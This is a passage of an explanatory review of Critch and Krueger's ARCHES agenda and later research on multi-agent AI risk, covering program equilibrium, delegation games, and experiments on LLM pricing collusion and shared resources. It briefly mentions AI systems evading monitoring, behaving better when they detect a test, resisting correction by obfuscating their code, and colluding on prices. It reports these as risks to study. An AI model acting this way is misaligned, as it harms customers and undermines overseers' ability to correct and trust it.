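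Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, 凤凰网 reports. These measures are closer to what Critch and Krueger wanted to know. A model that evades monitoring is harder to stop, and one that speeds up research has some of the technological autonomy that could make an AI prepotent. But the measures are harder to use as a limit, because a developer can't test a model's abilities until the model is at least partly built. Regulators would do best to use a low compute threshold to decide which developers to inspect, then test the models' abilities to decide what those developers may do next.

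### Social contract learning

A developer that passes every inspection may still sell systems that interfere with one another. Critch and Krueger propose "social contract learning", in which AI systems learn to respect the often unwritten terms on which people and institutions coexist. The phrase comes from the tradition in political philosophy that bases people's obligations on an agreement to form a society.

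ARCHES gives the example of a date between employees of two companies. The woman offers the man a chance to sell his company's products to hers at an absurdly high price. His company would profit, but he feels uncomfortable and may refuse, because she would be betraying her employer. He may never have read the relevant law, but he has learned what counts as decent business from living among other people, and he applies it when acting for his employer.

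An AI system would need something similar to follow its owner's instructions without doing too much damage to others. If factories all told their systems to buy electricity when it is cheapest, a system that had learned the norms for sharing a network might spread its purchases over the night, even though no rule required it and its owner had not asked it to.

Critch and Krueger recommend studying the problem in self-driving cars. When two such cars meet, at least four parties are involved, counting the cars and their passengers. Each car has to respect the other while protecting its own passenger well enough to keep them as a customer. The manufacturers also have to prevent thousands of cars from collectively causing unintended traffic jams. Researchers could train the cars on examples of human driving, including the small movements drivers make to show they are about to give way.

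Because a catastrophe can be an extreme form of disorder, machines that avoid small disruptions to society might also avoid disruptions large enough to cause human extinction. This seems right for disasters that begin with ordinary conflicts over resources, but it is less convincing for the machine economy, which could grow through trades that break no existing norm. Norms also change with the population that follows them. If a system learns what is acceptable by watching others, and most of the others are machines, it may learn a social contract that no human agreed to.

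The owner's incentives are another problem. A passenger in a hurry may prefer a car that never gives way, and a factory may buy software that ignores its neighbours. Systems that respect the social contract might then lose customers to systems that don't, unless a law or a network operator requires all of them to follow it. Critch and Krueger worry mainly that companies might put the cars on the road before understanding how they interact, or apply a method that works for cars to areas where it doesn't.

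### Reimplementation security

A system that respects other people is of limited use if a customer can download it and retrain it not to. "Reimplementation security" means preventing people from modifying or rebuilding an AI system in ways that would make it dangerous to others. Critch and Krueger compare it to making sure nobody can drug an employee who controls a company's bank account and persuade him to empty the account.

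ARCHES suggests three kinds of protection. Developers could obfuscate a program's code before release, so that people can use it without understanding it well enough to change or enlarge it. In a large laboratory, engineers could run experiments and make changes without being able to read the whole system. Authorities could monitor and restrict access to hardware powerful enough to reverse-engineer a nearly prepotent system. Machine learning might detect intruders in cloud services, and the software that companies use to forecast demand might help find large collections of computers elsewhere.

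ARCHES also suggests research on building some of the protection into the system's behaviour. A system that takes into account that it might be running on a hacker's computer could take extra precautions before doing something drastic, such as disabling part of an electrical grid. A system whose loyalties come from the whole history of the people and institutions that made it might be harder to redirect than one with a single setting for whom to serve. But a system that can reason about where it is running may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

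Since 2020, some developers have released open-weight models, which give everyone the access that reimplementation security is meant to prevent. They have good reasons, since outsiders can then study a model and run it without depending on one company. Critch and Krueger want protection to be proportional to the danger, so a harmless model would need little and a nearly prepotent one a great deal.

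The same methods could protect an AI system from the people who need to repair it. Critch and Krueger imagine a powerful system that resists correction by obfuscating its code so that no human can change it, or malicious software that makes infected computers almost impossible to clean. Obfuscation also conflicts with people's need to understand one another's systems. One compromise would be to let a trusted auditor, but not ordinary users, read the code, but then everyone would depend on the auditor's honesty and security.

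### Program equilibrium

The fourth direction concerns whether humans will keep a place among machines that deal with one another. Critch and Krueger tell a story about Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire specialists who study how search engines rank pages. Alice keeps falling behind, so she hires a firm of such specialists for the blog's layout and later for its headlines. In the end the firm writes whole posts in her place, although nobody forces her out and she has a reason for each step.

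Critch and Krueger want to find "human-compatible equilibria", meaning roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace a human with an AI system. They begin with "program equilibrium", a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two players each submit a computer program to play a game for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same.

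Let U1(p, q) be the first player's payoff when she submits program p and her opponent submits q, and let U2(p, q) be the opponent's payoff. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if U1(p, q) is at least U1(p′, q) for every alternative program p′, and U2(p, q) is at least U2(p, q′) for every q′. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player gains by changing her program alone. For Critch and Krueger, the important difference is that a player who wants to leave a program equilibrium wants to replace the whole agent.

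The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs used in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without access to each other's code, both players defect. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3, and if the other defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. Each gets 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

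Now suppose that both players submit the same program, which reads the other program's code, cooperates if that code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, her opponent's program will defect, and she will get 1 if her new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, so neither player has a reason to switch, and the two copies are in equilibrium.

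This program is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's code would make it defect. The ability to read code also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium if each player submits a program that always plays that player's equilibrium action.

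An equilibrium can also be unfair. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), players who can read code can sustain any achievable result that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone, which in this game is 1. For example, the first player's program might always cooperate while the second's cooperates half the time, with both defecting against any other program. The first player then gets an average of 1.5 and the second gets 4, but if the first player rejected this deal, she would get at most 1.

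### Cooperation by proof

A better program would cooperate with any trustworthy partner, not just a copy of itself. It could try to predict the other program by running it. But if the other program does the same, they keep running each other until the computer runs out of memory.

Programs known as FairBots avoid this by searching for a proof. A FairBot reads the other program and looks for a mathematical proof that the program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two FairBots might seem bound to defect, since each is waiting for evidence about the other. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem concerns a formal system that can prove the statement "if S has a proof, then S is true", and says that such a system can also prove S. The argument runs as follows:

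1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose that S has a proof. Each FairBot would then be able to find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and S would be true.
3. The FairBots' formal system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that S is true if S has a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S itself.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

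Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. In 2019 Critch proved a version of the theorem for limited searches. It shows that two such programs will still cooperate if each can search far enough, even if their code differs.

A FairBot is also hard to exploit. If its proofs are reliable, it never cooperates with a program that is going to defect against it, so no opponent can earn 5. The best an opponent can do is cooperate and get 3. Two FairBots that cooperate are therefore in program equilibrium. Critch and Krueger saw a danger in this result for humans, who can't publish their source code. Machines might form a very cooperative economy and leave people out because nobody can prove mathematically that a person is trustworthy.

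### A human, a model of the human, and an AI system

Their proposed solution is to let a program stand in for the human in the analysis. A human-compatible equilibrium consists of three things: a human H, a program P that models how H makes decisions, and an AI system Q. It has to meet two conditions:

- P and Q are in program equilibrium.
- The way P behaves with Q is an excellent prediction of how H behaves with Q.

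If both conditions hold, H and Q should have a stable relationship, at least to the extent that people and Q are willing to rely on P as a model of H. Critch and Krueger suggest using cognitive science to build P as a program that makes choices probabilistically. They also want P to use the structure of Löb's theorem, so that P and Q can reason about each other without running out of memory. They suggest that AI systems might later use such models to judge how cooperative the humans around them are.

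Humans might lose a role because they are too slow, they make worse decisions, or others can't verify what they will do. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the last two can matter. An AI system that cooperates gets 3 points if its partner is certain to cooperate. If its partner is a human who means to cooperate but defects by mistake 10 percent of the time, the AI system gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0, or 2.7 points on average. Each mistake leaves the AI system with 0 points but gives the human's side 5, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

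| How often the human cooperates | Average payoff to a cooperating AI system | Average payoff to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 3 | 3 |
| 99 percent | 2.97 | 3.02 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 4 |

A company whose human partner cooperates 90 percent of the time loses an average of only 0.3 points per interaction, and the 2.7 it gets is still far better than the 1 that each side gets from mutual defection. But over a thousand such interactions a day, the company would lose 300 points compared with using perfectly reliable partners. It therefore has a reason to switch to a machine, unless the human offers something else worth at least 0.3 per interaction or changing partners would lose more than it gains.

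The human could lose the role even if she always cooperates. Suppose the best available model can establish only that people like her cooperate at least 90 percent of the time. A cautious AI system would then value her at 2.7 and choose a machine with provable reliability instead.

The example also shows a gap in the proposed definition. Suppose Q cooperates with any partner program that cooperates with it at least 90 percent of the time, and defects against the rest, while P cooperates with Q exactly 90 percent of the time and never with any other program. The human's side gets 3.2. It would get less by cooperating more often, and at most 1 by cooperating less often. Q's owner gets 2.7 and would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. P and Q are therefore in program equilibrium, and if P models the human well, the relationship is human-compatible under the definition. But Q's owner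 would prefer a machine partner that would give it 3.

The gap exists because program equilibrium depends on whether each player wants to replace their own program. That fits Alice, who replaced herself, but it doesn't cover an employer or customer who leaves one partner for another, which is how many people would lose their work to AI. A fuller test would also have to include which other partners are available and what they offer.

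The AI system's cooperation is not guaranteed either. If the human cooperated 90 percent of the time whatever the AI system did, the system could defect and earn 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1, or 4.6, on average. Humans therefore need to recognise which program they are dealing with and withhold cooperation from one that would defect. They can't read millions of lines of code before each decision, so they would depend on auditors or other AI systems to check the program for them.

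Rules can also keep humans in a role. Critch and Krueger's simplest example is a game in which the other side asks "Are you human?" and rewards the player only if the answer is yes. They ask whether this is the only kind of game in which a human is practically irreplaceable. Laws that require human jurors work in much the same way, protecting the role for as long as people keep those laws, regardless of how well a machine could do the job.

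### Language models that read code

Work on these games used to require programs simple enough for formal proofs, which excluded most software. Language models have made a less formal approach practical, because they can write programs and read other people's. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests them in games where each player's program receives the opponent's source code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses language models as "approximate interpreters" that estimate what another program will do instead of proving it.

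This could reduce the disadvantage of being human. Suppose that when a language model reads a program and predicts that it will cooperate, the prediction is right 95 percent of the time. A cooperating partner can then expect 0.95 × 3, or 2.85, from a program that passes, compared with 2.7 from the human, so the machine's lead falls from 0.3 to 0.15. A partner also can't read a leading AI model the way it can read a FairBot's source code, because the model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of learned numbers. The partner might have to judge the model by its record, much as people judge one another.

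A FairBot that relies on approximate reading instead of mathematical proof is no longer guaranteed to be safe from exploitation. A programmer might add a misleading comment that doesn't change what the program does but persuades a language model that the program is harmless. Each player could then try to deceive the language model that reads their program.

Success could also be harmful. Critch and Krueger warn that research on human-compatible equilibria might help people build populations of AI systems that work very well with one another but badly with humans. Cooperation in a game can also hurt people who aren't playing. For example, if two shops cooperate by keeping prices high, pricing programs that read each other's code could sustain a cartel without the owners ever meeting. Each shop would get its payoff of 3 at the customers' expense.

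## When each system serves its user and the group still fails

Critch's main worry was that every system could do what its own user wants and together they could produce a result none of the users wanted. A cartel formed by two shops' pricing programs is a different failure, because the shops get what they want at their customers' expense. He told the Future of Life Institute that a lot could go wrong through "the aggregate behavior of individually aligned systems". If he was mistaken, there is much less reason to study multi/multi delegation separately.

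### Ten users and one externality

Critch's example was pollution. Alice drives because it gets her to work on time. Her exhaust harms everybody, including her, but she bears only a tiny share of the harm. Each person therefore has a reason to pollute, even though nobody wants everyone else to do it.

Suppose ten users each have an AI system. Each system can take an action that gives its user 2 points and takes 0.5 points from each of the ten users. Whatever the other nine systems do, acting leaves a system's own user 1.5 points better off, so a system that faithfully serves its user will act. If all ten act, each user gains 2 points and loses 5, ending up 3 points worse off than if no system had acted.

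None of these systems has malfunctioned or misunderstood its instructions, so testing one of them alone would not reveal the problem.

The harm grows with the number of users, although the incentive to act stays the same. The gains and losses cancel out with four users, but with a hundred, each user loses 48 points. This assumes that each action takes the same number of points from every user, however many users there are.

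The users could agree not to act, but the agreement would be fragile. If five of them sign, each signer loses 2.5 points instead of 3, so signing is worthwhile even if nobody else joins. But the five who stay out lose only 0.5 points each, and any signer who secretly breaks the agreement gains 1.5 points.

One could fairly object that these systems don't really serve their users, since every user would prefer that nobody acted. A better system might have negotiated an agreement among all ten. "Serving the user" can therefore mean either making the best choice given what everyone else does or getting everyone to do something better.

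### Delegation games

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), Sourbut, Hammond and Wood built a mathematical model that separates these abilities. In a delegation game, each person hands all decisions to one AI agent. The agents then play a game whose outcome matters to the people, and an agent's preferences may differ from its person's.

In the ARCHES report's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a fast autobahn and a slower beachfront road. If both choose the same road, they cause congestion. The first number in each cell is the first car's payoff.

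| | Second car takes the autobahn | Second car takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes the autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If they took different roads, they would average 4, and over many trips they could take turns on the faster road.

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

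- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match those of its own user. It is low if a car takes the autobahn when its passenger wanted to see the sea.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to the best result available to it, given what the others do. An agent that could get anything from 0 to 10 and gets 9 has a capability of 0.9.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another. It is limited here because each car wants the autobahn to itself.
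- Collective capability is how much the agents gain by cooperating. In this example, an average of 3 counts as 0 and an average of 4 counts as 1.

Any combination of scores on the four measures is possible, so a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Sourbut and colleagues prove that a group can lose almost everything it could have had even if every agent has perfect individual alignment and capability. For example, suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma pays each agent 99 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and its partner gets 0. Two faithful and competent agents both defect, so their users get 1 point each instead of 99.

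Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the users' average result can fall below the best possible average. In simplified notation:

loss ≤ A + r × [M + (1 − C) × G] + R

A depends on the misalignment between agents and their users, and M is what the agents lose through their own mistakes. C is collective capability, and G is the gap between the agents' best possible average payoff and their average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the users' units.

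If every agent is perfectly aligned and makes no mistakes, A and M are zero, but the rest of the formula remains. In the driving example, if each car's goals exactly match its passengers', the limit is (1 − C) × 1, so each passenger can still lose up to one point because the cars fail to cooperate.

The remainder R concerns fairness. Agents that cooperate perfectly will reach an efficient deal, but that deal might give one user nearly everything. The users' average then depends on whether the agents weigh each user's interests in the right proportion.

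Small mistakes can also matter much more in a group. An agent acting alone that falls 1 percent short of its best result loses only that 1 percent, but Sourbut and colleagues show that in some games, equally small errors by several agents can combine to destroy almost all the value.

The model assumes that each person has exactly one agent and that only the agents act, so nobody can shut an agent down, renegotiate or pass a law once the game begins. It also counts only people who have an agent, so the total leaves out harm to bystanders. Sourbut and colleagues tested the theorem on randomly generated games, which shows how the limit behaves but not how often real AI systems get into such situations.

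### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among agents by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, as with the district systems that all planned to use one battery.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents that have different goals, as with the ten users.
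- Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as price-fixing.

Hammond and colleagues cite Critch and Krueger for the claim that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. They also list seven factors that can lead to any of the three failures. Agents may have private information or be unable to make promises that others believe. Errors can spread through a network, and feedback loops can make prices or behaviour unstable, as in the 2010 flash crash. Competition may favour aggressive agents. A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, and it may be open to new kinds of attack.

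Critch's claim is mainly about conflict, because miscoordination can happen even when one person owns all the systems, and collusion may give every owner what they want. An experiment in which agents do badly together therefore supports his claim only if each agent served its own user well. Otherwise the group may have failed just because individual agents did their tasks badly, which is a single/single problem.

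We can't safely assume that each system serves its user well. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 leading models on 75 tasks in which an agent represents one party while talking to another whose interests may differ. Given seven written rules about loyalty, nine of the models kept harm to the person they represented to 20 percent of cases or less, but 20 percent is still a high rate for anyone hiring a negotiator.

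### Sharing a resource

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, come closest to testing the problem of the ten users. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with instructions either to be selfish or to favour the group. Each model then turned its own strategies into programs, so hundreds of agents could play without the expense of consulting a model at every move.

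In the public goods game, each player keeps a point or contributes it, and all players split double the total contributions equally. A contributor gets back half of their own point in a group of four but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, a disaster occurs unless at least half the players contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest a shared resource such as a forest, and if everyone harvests intensively in a single round while the stock is full, it never grows back.

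Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of more successful users. The table shows how well the groups did in the end, from 0 percent for the worst possible total to 100 percent for the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 percent | 4 percent |
| Collective risk | 57 percent | 23 percent |
| Common resource | 91 percent | 15 percent |

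In the larger groups, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with selfish agents, which mostly did as their users asked. In the public goods game, the selfish strategies contributed 8 to 14 percent of the time, compared with 39 to 68 percent for the group-minded ones. Users switched to selfish agents because those agents earned more, but the switching made almost everyone poorer, which is the failure that Critch described.

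Some of the losses had a simpler cause, miscoordination, in which agents share an aim but are bad at achieving it. In groups of 64 playing the common resource game, Gemini's strategies reached only 50 percent even when every agent had instructions to favour the group.

The design also makes cooperation difficult. The agents are anonymous, can't communicate and have only two options in each round, so they can't make agreements or build reputations. Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of risk, not a forecast. They used small models with little time to reason, though better reasoning may not be enough to produce cooperation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which most groups of language models failed to preserve a renewable resource, and others in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

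Training may help more. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that training each model to pursue its own objective could make it greedy, even though no one intended that. A different training method produced agents that still pursued their own objectives but cooperated with others and punished greedy players. So developers may be able to prevent some of these failures one agent at a time, if they train each agent among others and don't only test it alone.

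### Setting prices

In pricing experiments, the agents usually serve their owners well while customers pay more. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the best-known of these experiments, by Fish and colleagues. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. They were told to maximize long-run profit, but nobody told them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices. They still charged more than the competitive price. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's notes, it charged even more.

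Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, first checked that their agents, based on DeepSeek-R1, could follow a firm's objective. In simple cases with a known best price, the agents came within 5 percent of it. Two patient agents, instructed to value long-run profit, then priced 22 percent above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10 percent when one agent valued only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less information about past prices. Three patient agents raised prices by 36 percent, four by 11 percent and five by only 3 percent.

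In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found much stronger collusion among four sellers. He used the cheapest models from four companies, set their reasoning as low as possible, and ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each time. Markets in which all four sellers used Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72 percent for Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek.

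In the GPT markets, the agents let prices drift above even the monopoly price, which drove buyers away. Customers got no benefit from competition, and the owners got none of the extra profit. Because the agents failed their own owners too, this was largely a single/single failure. But in the Claude and Gemini markets, the owners did very well.

Mixing models from different companies did not reliably protect customers. Gemini tended to set a high price, and its rivals profited by charging slightly less. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded only about one time in five when a rival made a new price cut. Lee points out that the firm that raises the price may therefore not gain the most, which makes it harder to decide whom to hold liable.

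Pricing experiments support a different claim from Critch's, which is about outcomes that nobody wants. In the experiments, the sellers got the high profits they wanted, and the harm was an externality that fell on customers. Garra tested three remedies on a weaker replication with DeepSeek-V3.1. Warning the agents in their instructions reduced high prices less than either charging them expected damages for overpricing or adding another seller to the market.

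### Buying and haggling

Agents can also serve their users and leave the group better off. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees. One agent bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

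Anthropic secretly ran other versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. People with the weaker agent rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly the same as people with the stronger one.

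That is a difference in individual capability. It mostly moved money from one user to another, and the users as a group still gained from trading. But people would find it hard to correct a disadvantage they can't detect. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, in a market that Anthropic had not made very competitive.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a larger market, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. The customers' agents had to find the restaurant or contractor that met every requirement at the lowest price. Some models came close to the best possible outcome when given ideal search results, but with realistic search, most did worse when they had more options. Going from three search results to a hundred cut customers' total benefit by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning,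 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to the agents' mistakes, not to conflicting incentives. Their experiment is therefore mostly evidence about single/single delegation, even though hundreds of agents took part.

An individual flaw like this could still become a group problem. If most customers' agents take the first offer, businesses have more reason to answer quickly than to improve their food or lower their prices. Even a customer with a perfect agent would then have worse restaurants to choose from. The experiment didn't test this, because the businesses could not learn from earlier sales.

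### When agents hire agents

In all these experiments, a person's agent did the work itself. When agents create subagents, a request may pass through several agents before one acts on it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that a delegator must not only divide up a task but also transfer authority to act, responsibility for the work and accountability for the outcome. They think current systems mostly divide tasks by simple rules and neglect these transfers.

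The term "zone of indifference" comes from research on organizations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. For an AI model, this is roughly everything that its safety training and instructions don't forbid. In a long chain of agents, each may accept a reasonable-looking request and pass on a slightly distorted version.

For example, a shop owner asks her AI assistant to find out what competitors charge. The assistant passes the task to a research agent, which tells a third agent to copy every page of several websites by noon. This overloads a small site and takes it offline. No one told the third agent that the owner needed only prices. If each handover preserves the owner's intention 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, five handovers preserve it only 77 percent of the time.

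Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are technically permitted but ambiguous, and to ask a human when necessary. They also want "liability firebreaks" and stricter limits on authority for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. These measures would slow the work, so owners in a hurry might turn them off.

Better handovers would help the shop owner more than the ten users, whose requests are already clear. An agent that asked for confirmation would learn that its user does want the 2 points. Accountability would solve the problem only if it covered harm to the other nine. If each user had to compensate them, a user whose agent acted would gain 2 points and lose 5, so a faithful agent would refuse.

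That requires someone to know who caused the harm. Critch illustrated the difficulty with the example of a patient who gets a large medical bill because nobody checked in advance that her insurance would pay. The insurer, the doctor, the office staff and the patient could each have prevented it, none of them wanted it, and no one in particular is at fault. He said that this kind of failure "is what is going to kill humanity". Chains of agents could make such failures more common. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent keeps running after the person it worked for has died. There may then be nobody who has obligations and can be sued, as current law requires.

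### From small groups to a society

The arithmetic proves that faithful systems can make all their users worse off. The experiments show that current models do this in at least some games designed to make it possible, but they can't show how often people face such situations in real life or how much harm would follow.

Adding participants can improve or worsen outcomes. In Willis and colleagues' games, shared resources fared much worse in groups of 64 than in groups of four. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, collusion nearly disappeared with five sellers. The likely reason in both cases is that large groups find it harder to cooperate, which they must do to preserve a shared resource or maintain a cartel. A society with millions of agents should therefore worry more about its shared resources than about cartels, except in markets with only a few sellers. Lee's results suggest that four sellers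 may still be few enough for collusion.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting websites that went offline because programs collecting training data for AI companies made too many requests at once. These harms are real, but people noticed them, and they are far less severe than human extinction.

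The experiments leave out most of the ways people deal with shared problems, including laws, courts, reputations and the chance to change one's mind. They also leave out conditions that could make the problems worse, such as harm that builds up over decades or agents that act too fast for their owners to follow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* excludes from its analysis the gradual loss of human influence through many reasonable-looking handovers, because no single failure causes it.

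*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who suspects that people will "lose track/control" of millions of interacting agents. Another comment describes these interactions as more a catalyst for other risks than a risk in themselves. Both views are plausible, but neither is backed by measurements.

A more informative experiment would let users watch a shared resource decline and vote on limits while their agents were using it. If groups of 64 still exhausted the resource, that would be much better evidence for Critch's fear than a game in which nobody can intervene.

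## Whether attention should move, and how far it did

Studying how groups of AI systems fail takes time away from making single systems reliable, so showing that the problem exists is not enough to justify multi/multi research. In their preface, Critch and Krueger declined to argue that any of their research directions should come before the others. But three months later, Critch told the Future of Life Institute that anyone with no preference between transparency and multi-stakeholder delegation should "100%" choose delegation, provided they were making progress and it wouldn't ruin their career.

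### Problems that pay and problems that don't

Critch argued that AI companies will pay people to work on single/single alignment because their customers will demand it. Most of the world economy consists of selling things to individual customers and companies, and few of them will keep paying for a machine that doesn't do what they want. He counted the Netflix challenge, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, as an alignment problem. He also saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would forget that their products have to cope with changing conditions.

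He expected a second wave of commercial interest in transparency, fairness and accountability. In 2020 he saw no companies advertising for "transparency engineers", but he thought anyone who learned the subject then would be in high demand in ten years. This forecast has held up well so far, since several AI companies now have teams that study how their models work internally.

That left the hard problems that nobody makes money by solving, such as getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate. A country can make Uber's and Waymo's cars follow the same rules on its roads, but no regulator can do this for the whole world. Critch thought these leftover problems were "the ones that are most likely to kill us".

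His example of the unexpected medical bill shows why he thought so. The bill was no one person's fault, so nobody in particular has to fix the system that produced it. But if a big company's AI product hurts people, everyone knows to blame the company. Critch expected many thousands of people to make careers out of preventing that kind of harm. He didn't want to trivialise their work, but he thought it would happen without his encouragement.

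The argument has two gaps. People may neglect a problem because it isn't very dangerous, so neglect by itself doesn't show that multi/multi failures are likely to kill anyone. A problem can also attract a lot of money without being solved. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would make its inventor very rich, yet drug companies have searched for one for decades without success. Critch has a good case that companies will work on single/single alignment, but it doesn't follow that they will finish in time.

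### Ten research areas, scored

Five months after ARCHES, Critch did rank research, though he ranked ten existing fields rather than the twenty-nine directions. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gives the fields "entirely subjective" scores out of ten. "Helpfulness" takes account of how people are likely to use the results, including harmful uses. "Neglect" measures how far technical progress falls short of what he thought the world needed, so a fashionable field can still be neglected. He also added cases with no human stakeholder, for research that studies machines on their own.

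| Research area | Simplest case it applies to | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of decision-makers) | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | Single/single | 4 | 5 | 4 |
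| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (methods for group decisions) | Multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The three fields that involve several people average 7 for helpfulness, and the four single/single fields average 4.75. But the number of AI systems doesn't explain the scores. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems together by trial and error, gets only 2, because Critch expected it would mostly help companies deploy fleets of fast machines. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, gets 8 even though one person can use it on one system. Critch favoured work that lets people hold AI systems and their owners to account.

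He gave his lowest score for helpfulness to robustness and to preference learning, which teaches machines what people want. He wrote on the Alignment Forum website that contributions to alignment were "generally unhelpful to existential safety", because they hasten the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties. He apologised to anyone he offended. He did think alignment research was a good education for people who wanted to prevent extinction.

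Critch compared his concern to one he had in 2011, when a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng persuaded him that deep learning would take off and that someone would then have to make it safe. Other researchers told him it was too soon to think about alignment. In 2020 he thought alignment researchers were saying the same about what he called "AI civility".

A calculation in the review shows why he thought about society as a whole. Suppose people hand tasks to AI systems, or companies put the systems to new uses, a million times in all. To be even 55 percent sure that none of these uses causes a catastrophe, people would have to be about 99.99994 percent sure that each one won't, because 0.9999994 to the power of 1,000,000 is about 0.55. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe might sound acceptable to each company, but a million independent uses at that risk would carry a 63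 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

That is a reason both to want extremely safe systems and to look beyond them. If each use could cause a catastrophe by itself, better single/single work would directly reduce the total risk. Critch's conclusion also depends on the claim that much of the danger comes from how the uses combine.

Others share Critch's worry that alignment work can backfire. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes four problems that might cause alignment efforts to increase large-scale risks, and suggests ways to mitigate each. But its conclusion is milder than Critch's, since the paper is meant to help institutions that support alignment do it better.

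### Krueger and Shah disagree

Krueger didn't accept his co-author's premise. In an online discussion of the interview, he wrote that economic incentives would not get the simplest case, single/single delegation, solved "well-enough, soon enough". Both agreed, however, that multi/multi problems deserved preparation.

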